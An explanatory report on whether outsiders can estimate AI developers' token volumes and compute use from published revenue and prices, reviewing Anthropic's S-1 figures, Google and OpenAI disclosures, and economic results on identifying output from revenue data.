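# Inferring undisclosed AI output volumes from provider revenue and prices

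## What AI developers disclose and what monitors want to know

AI developers sell much of their output by the token, a small piece of text or other data that a model processes. They post their prices, and a few now publish revenue, but they seldom publish how many tokens their models process or how much computing power this takes. Economists often face this kind of gap, because most data on firms record sales in money and leave out physical output. Monitors can try to fill it for AI either by using statistical methods to infer each firm's output from the revenue and inputs of many firms, or by dividing revenue by price.

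The gap between what AI developers disclose and what monitors want to know can be wide even when a company publishes its finances, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has done. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before it first sells shares to the public, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026. It filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. According to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), the company reported audited revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025 and unaudited revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $17.0 billion in the third quarter. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), it also disclosed that it had 11,900 business customers worth more than $100,000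 a year each, up from 950 in September 2025.

Anthropic did not disclose any token counts, revenue per token or cost per token. It also did not disclose how much of its contracted computing capacity is running. Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to require such figures.

The closest thing to a volume figure is a report of how much price reductions lowered revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose about 47%, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced the increase by roughly $600 million. Adding that amount back gives growth of about 52%, which is a rough guide to how fast usage grew, because customers who switch to a more expensive model raise the figure without using more tokens. Without a starting volume, the growth rate also can't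 establish whether Anthropic's models processed a hundred trillion tokens in the quarter or several quadrillion.

### Tokens, prices and run rates

Most language models break text into tokens before they process it. A short common word is often a single token, and a long or rare one may take several. Developers usually charge separately for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model generates. The list price is the published price per million tokens. *OpenAI API pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026) reports list prices from OpenAI's price page in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive of the four models compared, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while the small model Luna cost $0.20 and $1.20. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the same prices for Claude Fable 5.1 as for GPT-6 Astra. These prices are for the application programming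 interface (API), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. People who use a chatbot on a monthly plan pay a flat fee instead.

Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Training is the earlier stage, in which the developer builds the model by fitting it to large amounts of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that training takes. Both stages use much the same kind of hardware, which is one reason it is hard to learn much about either from a company's total spending on computing power.

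A company calculates run-rate revenue by scaling its revenue over a short recent period, often a month, up to a year. Fortune (2026) gave Anthropic's run rate as $47 billion in May 2026. That is about $3.9 billion a month, which agrees well with the $11.6 billion the company later reported for the second quarter. But Anthropic received far less than $47 billion in the year to May, having taken in $4.6 billion in all of 2025. For a firm growing this fast, an analyst who mistakes the run rate for the past year's revenue will overstate its past output several times over.

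Revenue definitions also differ. OpenAI has preferred "annual recurring revenue", which The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month* defines as the yearly value of active subscriptions and contracts, typically without one-time payments. OpenAI's figure passed $20 billion at the end of 2025, up from $6 billion a year earlier. It combines ChatGPT subscriptions and API sales, so the share from customers who pay by the token is unknown.

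### What each developer publishes

Google does nearly the reverse of Anthropic, publishing its token counts but not the revenue those tokens earn. In the June *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026), Google reported 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, up from 9.7 trillion two years before. Its APIs accounted for about 19 billion a minute, or some 820 trillion a month. That is about a quarter of the total, so most of Google's tokens seem to pass through its own products, such as Search and the Gemini app, where people do not pay by the token. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, tracks the API figure by quarter, from 7 billion a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later.

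Alphabet, Google's parent, discloses no revenue figure that matches that series. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Google Cloud took in $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That figure combines sales of AI models with everything else the cloud business sells, including computing infrastructure rental. Dividing it by Google's API tokens would therefore not give a price per token. Alphabet also gives no revenue for the Gemini app, as Rijo points out.

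OpenAI does not disclose its token volumes on a regular schedule. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI — Monthly API Calls* cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for an API rate of over 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025.

The published figures on compute are mostly sums of money. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure, and the company also publishes its quarterly compute costs. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's filing, some running past 2031. Commitments are a poor measure of present activity. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so much of the capacity it has agreed to pay for may not be running yet.

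| Developer | Revenue | List price per million tokens | Tokens processed | Compute | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Quarterly accounts; $17.0bn in Q3 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1: $10 input, $50 output | None | Costs and commitments in dollars; no physical quantity | Strauss and O'Reilly; *Anthropic IPO Preview*; Nolan |
| OpenAI | Occasional annualised figures; over $20bn at end of 2025 | GPT-6 Astra: $10 input, $50 output | Occasional API rates; over 6bn a minute in October 2025 | No regular figure | The Decoder; Adi; Longterm Wiki |
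| Google | Google Cloud as a whole, $30.71bn in Q3 2026; no line for Gemini | Gemini 4 Argon: $2 headline rate | API rate each quarter; nearly 32bn a minute in Q3 2026 | Company-wide commitments in dollars; no physical quantity | Xinhua; Rijo; Rijo |

None of the three publishes both revenue and token counts for the same set of sales. If one did, anyone could calculate its average price per token and might use that price as a benchmark for its competitors.

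### Three quantities a monitor might want

A monitor here is anyone outside the company who tries to track what it does, such as a regulator, a government safety institute or an independent researcher. When a monitor asks how much AI a company is producing, the question can mean at least three things, and revenue is much more useful for answering some than others.

The number of tokens served shows how heavily people and businesses use a model. It also helps put reports of misuse in proportion, since a thousand cases among a million requests is a much higher rate than a thousand among a billion. Of the three quantities, it is the most closely related to revenue, because API customers buy tokens.

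A monitor who knew a developer's total computing capacity, and how much of it went to inference for customers, could estimate how much was left for training new models or running existing ones inside the company, where outsiders see little. Converting tokens to inference compute also requires the number of operations per token. This number varies by model, and large developers rarely publish it. Free users and the company's own staff also use capacity without paying by the token.

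Training compute is a rough guide to how capable a model is likely to be, and some laws use it to set requirements. The European Union's AI Act, for example, attaches extra duties to models trained with more than a set amount. Of the quantities monitors want to know, training compute is the hardest to infer from revenue. A model still in training brings in no revenue, and two developers with identical sales may have trained models of very different sizes. Any estimate based on sales has to be indirect, using what the company spends and what it has left after serving its customers.

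### Identification, and two problems that are easy to confuse

Whether any of this can be inferred from revenue depends partly on what economists call identification. A quantity is identified if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. A lack of identification is a different problem from scarce or noisy data, which collecting more data can fix.

Revenue alone is not enough to determine how many tokens a developer sells. A developer that takes in $10 million a day could be selling 2 trillion tokens at $5 per million or 10 trillion at $1 per million. Another thousand days of revenue figures would not help, since for each day the analyst could again pick any price and find a quantity to match. If the analyst learns that the price was $5 per million, a single day's revenue is enough to calculate that the developer sold 2 trillion tokens that day.

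Sometimes an analyst can work out the ratio of two developers' outputs but not the outputs themselves. Suppose two developers charge the same price, which the analyst does not know, and one earns $10 million and the other $30 million. The second has sold three times as many tokens, whatever the price. An economist would say that the ratio is identified, and that the analyst knows the level of output only "up to" a constant. Setting that constant is a normalisation, and a quantity or price known from elsewhere that settles it is an anchor. For example, one reliable token count from either developer would let the analyst calculate how many tokens each sold.

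With this vocabulary it is possible to separate two problems that look alike.

In the revenue-only problem, the analyst sees neither price nor quantity. Economists who study manufacturing from official surveys are usually in this position, with data on each plant's sales, materials, labour and capital but not on how much it made. They have argued since 1944 over whether physical output can be recovered from such data. Chow, Kasahara and Sugita (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Production Function and Consumer Demand Function*, prove that it can, up to two constants, if firms and markets meet certain conditions. Their method recovers each firm's price and output by using the additional information in its inputs, since how much material a firm buys depends on its productivity and the demand it faces. The first constant, location, shifts the logarithm of every firm's output by the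 same amount, which leaves the ratios between firms intact, as with the two developers above. The second, scale, multiplies log output. While scale is unknown, the analyst can rank firms by output but cannot tell whether one produced twice as much as another or four times as much.

In the posted-price problem, the price is public, so an analyst might estimate the number of tokens by dividing a company's revenue by its price per token. This requires no theorem or data from other firms. The hard part is finding the effective price, which is revenue divided by all the tokens processed, after discounts and averaged over cheap and expensive models. The list price is only a stand-in for it. Adi's figures show some of the variation in price, with output from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol costing $20 per million tokens on standard service and $10 in batches. If a developer's effective price is half the list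 price that the analyst uses, the estimate will be half the true number of tokens.

The revenue-only problem applies to AI developers even though they post prices, because customers do not always pay those prices. The less an analyst trusts the list price, the more their position resembles that of the economist with the factory survey, who has revenue and some knowledge of inputs but must estimate price and quantity together.

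## Why revenue alone does not reveal quantity

Suppose that Firm A and Firm B each earn $100 in a day, but Firm A sells 100 units at $1 and Firm B sells 10 units at $10. Knowing what they spent on materials isn't enough to determine these quantities either. If both spent $40, the figures would be equally consistent with each firm making 50 units and selling them at $2. To turn materials into units, the analyst has to know how many units the materials yield.

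Economists describe this conversion with a production function, a formula that calculates a firm's output from its materials, labour and capital, scaled by its productivity. Productivity is how much the firm makes relative to others with the same inputs. An analyst who knew the function and each firm's productivity could calculate output without observing it, so much of the research on the revenue-only problem is about whether revenue data are enough to work out the production function.

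Marschak and Andrews (1944), in *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production*, explained that firms choose their inputs using knowledge about themselves that the analyst lacks. A highly productive firm tends to buy more inputs, so a comparison of large and small firms mixes the effect of the inputs with the effect of productivity. This problem would exist even with perfect counts of output. Using revenue instead adds another, because inputs also respond to demand. A firm whose product becomes popular buys more materials and may also raise its price, in which case its revenue grows faster than its output. If a firm expands by undercutting its rivals, its revenue grows more slowly than its output.

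Revenue tracks output reliably if every firm sells at the same market price, as under perfect competition. Marschak and Andrews, quoted by Chow and colleagues, thought problems would arise "if we drop, as we realistically must, the assumption of perfect competition". Fifty years later, Klette and Griliches (1994), in *The Inconsistency of Common Scales Estimators when Output Prices are Unobserved*, complained that much of the later literature seemed to have neglected this point. Griliches and Mairesse, in *Production Functions*, found that researchers had instead concentrated on the productivity problem, using thinner and thinner slices of data and making other problems worse. They called for data on individual firms' prices.

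### How revenue responds to inputs

An input's output elasticity is the percentage rise in physical output from using 1% more of that input, and its revenue elasticity is the percentage rise in revenue from the same increase. Revenue data can at best show the revenue elasticity, and how far it falls short of the output elasticity depends on the firm's market power.

Let η be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which a firm's sales fall when it raises its price by 1%. To sell 1% more, the firm has to cut its price by about 1/η per cent, so its revenue rises by only 1 − 1/η per cent. It follows that

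revenue elasticity = output elasticity × (1 − 1/η).

The same η determines the markup, which is price divided by marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. A firm that maximises profit expands until the revenue from one more unit, price × (1 − 1/η), equals marginal cost. Its markup is therefore 1 ÷ (1 − 1/η), and substituting this into the formula above gives

revenue elasticity = output elasticity ÷ markup.

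If η is 5, for example, the markup is 1.25. If 1% more materials yields 0.5% more output, revenue rises by 0.4%. An analyst who measures 0.4 cannot distinguish this firm from one with an output elasticity of 0.4 and no market power, or one with an output elasticity of 0.6 and a markup of 1.5.

### A markup estimate that always equals one

If the analyst could measure the markup separately, the formula would give the output elasticity. The usual way to measure the markup starts with a flexible input, one the firm can adjust within the period after seeing current demand and productivity. Suppose materials are flexible and a firm spends $40 of its $100 revenue on them. Buying 1% more materials costs $0.40. If their output elasticity is 0.5, output rises by 0.5%, which is worth $0.50 at the current price. Price is therefore 1.25 times marginal cost. In general, the markup equals the input's output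 elasticity divided by the share of revenue spent on it, here 0.5 divided by 0.4.

The firm's accounts give the share but not the output elasticity, so researchers without data on quantities have often used the revenue elasticity instead. Bond, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Some unpleasant markup arithmetic*, show that the estimated markup is then exactly one for every firm, whatever its true markup. In the example, the extra $0.40 of materials adds just $0.40 to revenue, because the firm has to lower its price to sell the additional output. A profit-maximising firm keeps buying materials until the last dollar it spends on them brings in one dollar of revenue, which makes the revenue elasticity equal to the revenue share. This holds whatever the shape of the demand curve, and whether rivals compete by setting prices or quantities.

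Bond and colleagues argue that markups estimated from revenue contain no information about the true markup. Klette and Griliches had already shown that using revenue instead of quantity biases the output elasticity downward, and other economists often took this to mean that revenue-based markups were too low but still informative.

Published estimates based on revenue don't cluster around one, which Bond and colleagues attribute to other errors. If a firm incurs costs when it changes how much of an input it uses, the estimate reflects those costs. If some of the input goes into marketing, the estimate changes for reasons unrelated to the markup. Statistical estimates of the revenue elasticity are also prone to bias. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the production-based markup as a residual that includes the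 effects of misspecified models, data limitations and unobserved frictions. An estimate of 1.3 is therefore weak evidence that a firm charges 30% above marginal cost.

To recover the output elasticity from revenue, economists would normally look for an instrument, something that changes a firm's use of materials but is unrelated to the unobserved part of its revenue. Here the unobserved part includes the firm's price. If materials become cheaper for one firm, it buys more of them, makes more and cuts its price to sell the extra. The cost of materials is therefore not a valid instrument, and neither is a change in productivity, for the same reason. Bond and colleagues argue that this problem is unavoidable because the firm chooses its price and its materials together, using the same information.

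They find an exception when marginal cost and the markup are both constant. A surge in demand then leads the firm to buy more materials without changing its price. In their example, this requires materials to have an output elasticity of exactly one, and they doubt that many real firms meet these conditions.

### Why more production data does not help

Van Dijcke (2024) proves a more general result in *On the Non-Identification of Revenue Production Functions*. The analyst sees every firm's inputs, input prices and revenue, but not how much each firm produces or what it charges. The result assumes that firms minimise costs, but not that they maximise profit, and the production function can take any of the forms in common use. Van Dijcke shows that, apart from random shocks, revenue is then a function of things the analyst observes. Even knowing that function exactly would not let the analyst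 determine the production function or any firm's productivity.

The case of a single flexible input makes it clear why. Price equals markup times marginal cost. The markup is the output elasticity divided by the revenue share, and marginal cost is spending on the input divided by the output elasticity and by output. When the analyst multiplies these together, and then by output to get revenue, both the elasticity and output cancel. What remains is

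revenue = spending on the input ÷ share of revenue spent on it.

This is true of any firm by definition. For both Firm A and Firm B, it just means that $40 divided by 0.4 is $100.

Revenue also doesn't reflect productivity gains. A firm that becomes 10% more productive makes 10% more output from the same inputs, so its marginal cost falls proportionally. If its markup stays constant, its price falls by the same proportion and its revenue doesn't change.

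Because of this cancellation, the assumption that economists have relied on most when they do have output data doesn't help here. The assumption is that productivity follows a Markov process, in which this year's productivity depends on last year's plus a surprise that the firm could not have foreseen. The firm's decisions last year can't be related to that surprise, so a researcher can try different production functions, calculate the surprises that each implies, and keep the one whose surprises are unrelated to past decisions. But calculating a surprise requires comparing the firm's actual output with the output predicted from its inputs, which is impossible without output data. And since productivity has dropped out of the revenue equation, an assumption about how productivity evolves adds nothing to that equation.

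Revenue data still support only limited conclusions. In a Cobb-Douglas production function, where each input has a constant output elasticity, Van Dijcke finds that revenue data identify the ratio of the elasticities of labour and materials if the firm can adjust both inputs in the short run. An analyst might learn that the elasticity of materials is twice that of labour, but not whether the two are 0.4 and 0.2 or 0.6 and 0.3. Because the firm can't adjust capital in the short run, the data don't reveal anything about capital's elasticity.

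Some common remedies fail for related reasons. Dividing revenue by an industry price index removes the average movement in prices but leaves the difference between A's $1 and B's $10. Data on input prices add no information because the revenue equation already contains those prices. The growth rate of revenue adds none either. Since the equation already uses everything on the production side, Van Dijcke concludes that further information has to come from demand, meaning how much customers will buy at each price. A restriction on demand may still not be enough, so researchers have to prove in each case that it works. The 2026 theorem of Chow and colleagues restricts demand without choosing a formula for it.

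### Earlier solutions and what they assume

Klette and Griliches did choose a formula. They assumed that every firm in an industry faces the same constant elasticity of demand, η. If a firm's revenue is adjusted for the industry's average price, this assumption gives

log revenue = (1 − 1/η) × log output + (1/η) × log industry output + the firm's own demand shocks.

A firm that expands by itself has to cut its price. If the whole market expands while the firm's output stays the same, its price rises relative to the average by 1/η per cent for each 1% of market growth. The industry term therefore allows a researcher to estimate η from how firms' revenue responds to industry growth, and to use it to convert revenue elasticities into output elasticities.

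Klette and Griliches tried this on Norwegian plants that made metal products and machinery between 1983 and 1989. In one industry group, treating revenue as output implied that 1% more of all variable inputs raised output by 0.91%, which would make larger plants less efficient. The estimated demand elasticity was about 6.2, which implies prices roughly 1.19 times marginal cost. Correcting for this modest markup raised the output gain from 0.91% to about 1.10%, turning apparent diseconomies of scale into economies of scale. But they had no prices for individual plants, so they couldn't check whether the corrected figure was right.

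Constant elasticity is a strong assumption. It gives every firm in the industry the same markup, which rules out much of what economists want to study, and it also causes a problem when recovering quantities. When η is greater than one, revenue always rises with output along a given demand curve, so two firms with equal revenue on the same curve must have equal output. The method would therefore treat A and B as having sold the same amount, unless the analyst could measure whatever makes customers pay ten times as much for B's product. *Measuring Markups with Revenue Data* (Kirov, Mengano and Traina, 2023) explains that the economist Jan De Loecker relaxed the assumption in 2011 by giving each product its own demand elasticity. Each product's elasticity is still constant.

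Another solution is to assume constant returns to scale, which requires no information about demand. Under this assumption, doubling all inputs doubles output, so the output elasticities add up to one. Suppose a firm with $100 of revenue spends $40 on materials and $40 on labour, has no other costs, and can adjust both inputs freely. The two elasticities must be in proportion to spending, so each is 0.5, and the markup is 1.25. This is a partial exception to Van Dijcke's conclusion, and Van Dijcke acknowledges that macroeconomists can identify the production function by combining constant returns with a specific formula for it.

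Real firms also have capital that they can't adjust quickly. Flynn, Gandhi and Traina addressed this in 2019 by assuming constant returns at every scale of production. According to Kirov and colleagues, fixing the returns to scale leaves fewer unknown elasticities, so researchers can use variation in the data to estimate the elasticity of the flexible input. If the assumption is wrong, the estimated markup will be wrong too. In the simple example with two flexible inputs, if true returns were 1.10 instead of one, the method would understate the markup by about 9%.

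Kirov and colleagues adopt constant returns too, but add two assumptions of their own. They suppose that a firm's markup depends on things the researcher can observe or control for, such as its inputs, its market share and whether it exports. They also apply the Markov assumption to revenue productivity, which is price multiplied by physical productivity. Their method then proceeds in steps:

1. Regress the share of revenue that firms spend on a flexible input on the factors that determine markups. This gives each firm's revenue elasticity.
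2. Choose a form for the production function that has constant returns, and calculate the surprises in revenue productivity that different elasticities would imply.
3. Keep the elasticities for which the surprises are unrelated to the firm's capital and to its revenue elasticity in the previous period.
4. Divide the output elasticity by the revenue share to get the markup.

The method works only if something changes markups without affecting the production function. Its advantage over the older approach is that revenue productivity, unlike physical productivity, does not cancel out of revenue. But revenue productivity includes the price, which the firm sets in response to its customers and rivals, so assuming that it follows a Markov process is partly an assumption about demand and competition, even though the method specifies no demand curve. Kirov and colleagues cite earlier research that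 found revenue productivity to be about as persistent as physical productivity. This is reassuring, but persistence does not establish that only last year's value matters. They also note that their method does not fit firms that rarely change prices or that set low prices now to build a customer base.

### Evidence from data with real quantities

A few datasets record both revenue and physical output, which makes it possible to check how much error comes from using revenue in place of quantity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Markup Estimation* (De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti, 2025) estimated the markups of French manufacturers both ways. Within sectors, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.63, rising to 0.80 for changes over time. The revenue-based estimates got the average level of markups wrong but captured the trend fairly accurately. In a simulated economy with known markups,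 revenue-based estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true values.

These correlations appear to conflict with the claim that revenue-based markups contain no information. De Ridder and colleagues explain that the claim holds if researchers estimate the revenue elasticity, which they usually don't. Standard methods rely on instruments such as the previous period's inputs, which have little correlation with prices in the French data. The resulting estimate tends to fall between the revenue elasticity and the output elasticity.

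When firms share the same output elasticity, an error in it affects comparisons between their markups less than the markups themselves. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.6 and two firms spend 40% and 50% of their revenue on the input. Their markups are 1.5 and 1.2. A researcher who wrongly puts the elasticity at 0.5 gets 1.25 and 1.0. Both markups are too low, but the ratio between them is correct. I expect such comparisons to be less reliable where firms use very different technologies, and De Ridder and colleagues suggest that these differences may be one reason the French estimates don't agree more closely.

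Price differences matter even for products that look uniform. Klette and Griliches cite a study that found significant price differences between firms in the US hydraulic cement industry, even after adjusting for the mix of products. Using each firm's own prices instead of an industry index changed the estimates of the production function and productivity growth.

The French results are encouraging for comparing market power across firms, but much less so for counting units. To calculate a quantity from a markup, an analyst also needs the marginal cost of a unit in dollars. Firm A and Firm B could both have a markup of 1.25, even if a unit's marginal cost is $0.80 at A and $8 at B. Even perfect estimates of their markups would not show which of them sold 100 units.

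## Whether frontier AI developers meet the theorem's conditions

The theorem of Chow and colleagues shows that revenue and input data can reveal each firm's price and output, up to two constants, but only if firms and markets meet certain conditions. They applied their method to Chilean manufacturing, where hundreds of plants compete and each presumably buys materials as it needs them. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and they arrange most of their computing power long before they use it. Extending the proof could fix some of these mismatches. The mismatch in the flexible input is the hardest to fix, because the method infers a firm's productivity from how much of that input the firm buys.

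### Few firms and close rivals

The theorem assumes a random sample of firms large enough to show how revenue and inputs vary across the industry. Chow and colleagues' smallest Chilean sample had 391 plants. Even with that many plants and a simple formula for production, the estimated average markup of 1.66 had a standard error of 0.155, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.36 to 1.96. They warn that estimating markups without the formula would require far more firms than a typical manufacturing dataset contains.

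*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted ten creators of closed models, which customers can use only on the creator's terms. The count covers OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many AI providers, and it did not change between April and December 2025. It would not help much if these companies published accounts more often, because the method compares firms within the same period. An analyst could pool many periods by assuming that demand and technology stayed the same, but none of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in late 2025 existed ten months earlier. The condition therefore fails because there are too few firms, and no statistical technique can fix this.

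The theorem also assumes monopolistic competition, in which each firm sells a distinct product and is too small for its decisions to affect the market. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover oligopoly, where a few firms react to each other. Frontier developers probably do react to each other. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 have identical list prices, which could reflect price matching or just similar costs. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, presents a model in which a developer's best response to a cheap open-source rival is to cut prices for mid-range users.

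However, Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model mostly took usage from older versions and had little effect on other companies' models. If customers rarely switch developers, each developer has something close to its own market, and its rivals' decisions matter less. This evidence concerns new models, though, and customers may respond differently to price changes. An analyst could add an explicit model of how developers compete, but the recovered quantities would then depend on that model.

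### One demand curve for very different models

The theorem assumes that firms with the same observable characteristics face the same demand curve, except for a single demand shock that wears off after a fixed number of periods. Productivity persists, so the method can distinguish an efficient firm from one that is temporarily popular.

AI developers differ in lasting ways that are hard to observe. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%. Customers evidently pay for something the benchmarks don't measure.

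Chow and colleagues offer two ways to handle lasting differences in demand. One is to find something that changes a firm's productivity without affecting demand, such as research aimed only at cutting costs. This would be hard to find at an AI developer, because a new model often changes both the cost of serving customers and what they will pay. For the same reason, AI developers are unlikely to meet the theorem's condition that demand shocks be independent of productivity shocks.

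The other option is to treat lasting quality differences as part of productivity. The theorem then recovers quality-adjusted output, so a developer with a better model counts as producing more than a rival that processes the same number of tokens. This measure may suit an economist, but a monitor cannot use it to determine how many tokens the developer served.

Demand must also be sensitive enough to price. A profit-maximising firm never operates where its price elasticity is below one, because it could raise its price, sell less and earn more. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower had only about 0.5–0.7% more usage, which, taken literally, is an elasticity of less than 0.1. However, this is weak evidence that the condition fails, because the study compares different models, and the expensive ones tend to be better, which hides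 much of the effect of price.

### Computing power bought in advance

In the theorem, materials are the flexible input, and a firm sets its labour and capital before the period begins. For an AI developer, the natural equivalent is the computing power that runs its models. But Anthropic typically contracts for this 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that leases aircraft and must start paying when the planes arrive, whether or not it fills the seats.

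Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the company's cloud commitments at at least $475 billion, much of which it owes regardless of how much its customers use. Those customers can often cut their usage with little or no notice. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the supply contracts last one to 20 years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes further long-term leases, including more than a gigawatt of systems built on TPUs, Google's AI chips. These commitments make computing power look more like a fixed cost, such as a factory building, than a cost that varies with output, such as materials.

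Forlini reports that Anthropic's compute costs were $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 48% of revenue. The growth rates that Strauss and O'Reilly give imply a share of a little over 70% in the first quarter and about 58% in the third. If compute were a flexible input with a constant output elasticity, the usual formula, which divides that elasticity by compute's share of revenue, would imply that Anthropic's markup rose by about half and then fell by a sixth within nine months. More likely, the share changed because capacity arrived on a schedule that Anthropic had agreed to before it knew how strong demand would be.

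These costs also include research, which produces no tokens for customers in the current period. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. The $12.1 billion total exceeds the roughly $9 billion implied by the quarterly compute figures, so it probably includes other items. Revenue was $16.28 billion. If tokens rise in proportion to serving costs (an output elasticity of one), the formula gives a markup of about 6.8. Mistakenly including the research spending would reduce it to about 1.3.

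Even when its total capacity is fixed, a developer can adjust how much compute it uses for serving by moving chips to or from research. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to decide which workloads run on which chips. Serving compute is therefore a plausible flexible input, but the analyst still lacks its price. A developer pays its supplier nothing extra when it moves a chip from research to serving. The relevant price is the value of the research it gives up, which its accounts do not record and which may differ between developers.

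### Short-term purchases and shortages

Developers can buy some compute at shorter notice. Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. That is about half of Anthropic's implied compute costs for the quarter. Short-term compute is the best candidate for the theorem's flexible input because a developer can buy it after seeing current demand.

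An analyst would have to value all of a developer's compute at the price of an additional unit, though. Suppose a developer has 80 units of compute under contract at $1 each, buys 20 more at $2, and earns $400. It spends $120, or 30% of revenue. But another unit would cost $2, and at that price its 100 units are worth $200, or 50% of revenue. With an output elasticity of 0.6, the correct markup is 1.2, while the share in the accounts gives 2.0. To make this correction, the analyst would need to know the physical amount of compute, which Anthropic doesn't publish. The analyst would also need to know how much of it went to serving customers.

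Other contracts are only partly flexible. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity until May 2029, with either side free to cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic can't adjust this payment much within a quarter, but it could cancel the contract within a year. Longer accounting periods would therefore make more of its inputs flexible. But Chow and colleagues' estimator needs at least four periods, and four 18-month periods would take six years, long enough for the models, prices and customers all to change.

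A shortage causes a different problem. IDC (2026) observed in May that the market for Nvidia capacity did not fully meet the largest developers' needs. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers also develop AI themselves, and Forlini reports its warning that they might "prioritize their own compute needs". The theorem assumes that every firm keeps buying the flexible input until the last dollar spent on it brings in one dollar of revenue. A developer that cannot get enough compute has to stop earlier. In general,

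revenue elasticity = share of revenue spent on compute × revenue from one more dollar of compute.

If a developer spends 40% of its revenue on compute and one more dollar of compute would bring in $1.25 of revenue, its revenue elasticity is 0.5. With an output elasticity of 0.6, its markup is 1.2. An analyst who assumes that the last dollar of compute brings in exactly one dollar would calculate a markup of 1.5, which is too high. If the developer has unused capacity, the same assumption would make the calculated markup too low, because another dollar of compute would bring in less than a dollar of revenue.

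Rationing also undermines the step in which the analyst infers productivity from purchases. A developer already using all the compute it can get can't buy more when its productivity rises, so its purchases reflect how much suppliers would sell rather than how productive it is.

Developers may also choose not to maximise current profit. According to the Toulouse School of Economics piece, the industry's simple per-token prices suggest that providers put adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit. Such a developer would buy compute past the point where it pays for itself today, so the formula would understate its markup. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against other aims. This makes strict profit maximisation a less safe assumption, though it does not prove that Anthropic prices differently from an ordinary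 company.

Another difficulty is that prices rarely change. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models on OpenRouter changed price in only 0.9% of weekly observations, weighted by usage. When demand surges and the price stays the same, the developer serves more requests or turns some away. The theorem assumes that the developer's response maximises profit, but it may not.

The theorem also requires firms to be price-takers in the market for materials, meaning they are too small to influence the prices they pay. Anthropic negotiates some of the largest computing contracts in the world with companies that also invest in it, compete with it and buy its models. Google can run its models on its own chips, so much of its compute has no market price. Chow and colleagues show that their proof still holds if the price of materials varies with observable characteristics. Using this extension would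 require detailed contract terms, and Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic has not yet filed its contracts with its main cloud suppliers.

### What the method would recover

Even if developers met every condition, the method would leave location and scale undetermined, so it could only rank developers by output. Because scale multiplies log output, it also multiplies the output elasticities. Assuming constant returns to scale, which makes those elasticities add up to one, would therefore determine the scale, and an analyst might then learn that a developer produced twice as much as OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI's API was processing over 6 billion tokens a minute at the time, so the other developer would have been producing over 12 billion a minute, or over 500 trillion a month.

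That calculation is valid only if the anchor covers the same sales as the revenue data. OpenAI's count covers only its API, but its revenue figure also includes ChatGPT subscriptions, so the estimate for the other developer would be wrong by an unknown factor.

Token counts from two developers would determine both constants without any assumption about returns to scale. The estimates would be more reliable if the two developers' volumes were far apart. Google's API rate of 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 was so close to OpenAI's that a small error in either firm's estimated output would cause a large error in scale. The constants can also change between periods, so measuring growth would require either new token counts or a reliable price index for the industry.

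### Companies that host open-weight models

The theorem fits better where many companies sell access to the same models. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and charge customers to use it. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 inference providers on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. Companies that host open models accounted for most of the growth. Fourteen open models each had at least ten providers, and some had more than 20.

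These hosts come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. Many are small enough that one host's decisions barely affect the rest of the market. Those that rent processors by the hour can quickly change how many they use, at a price they don't control. The hosts also change their own prices more often. Weighted by usage, open models changed price in 10.5% of weekly observations, more than ten times the rate for closed models. Hosts such as Groq and Cerebras, which use chips of their own design, fit less well, though the theorem allows production to differ with observable characteristics such as who owns the hardware.

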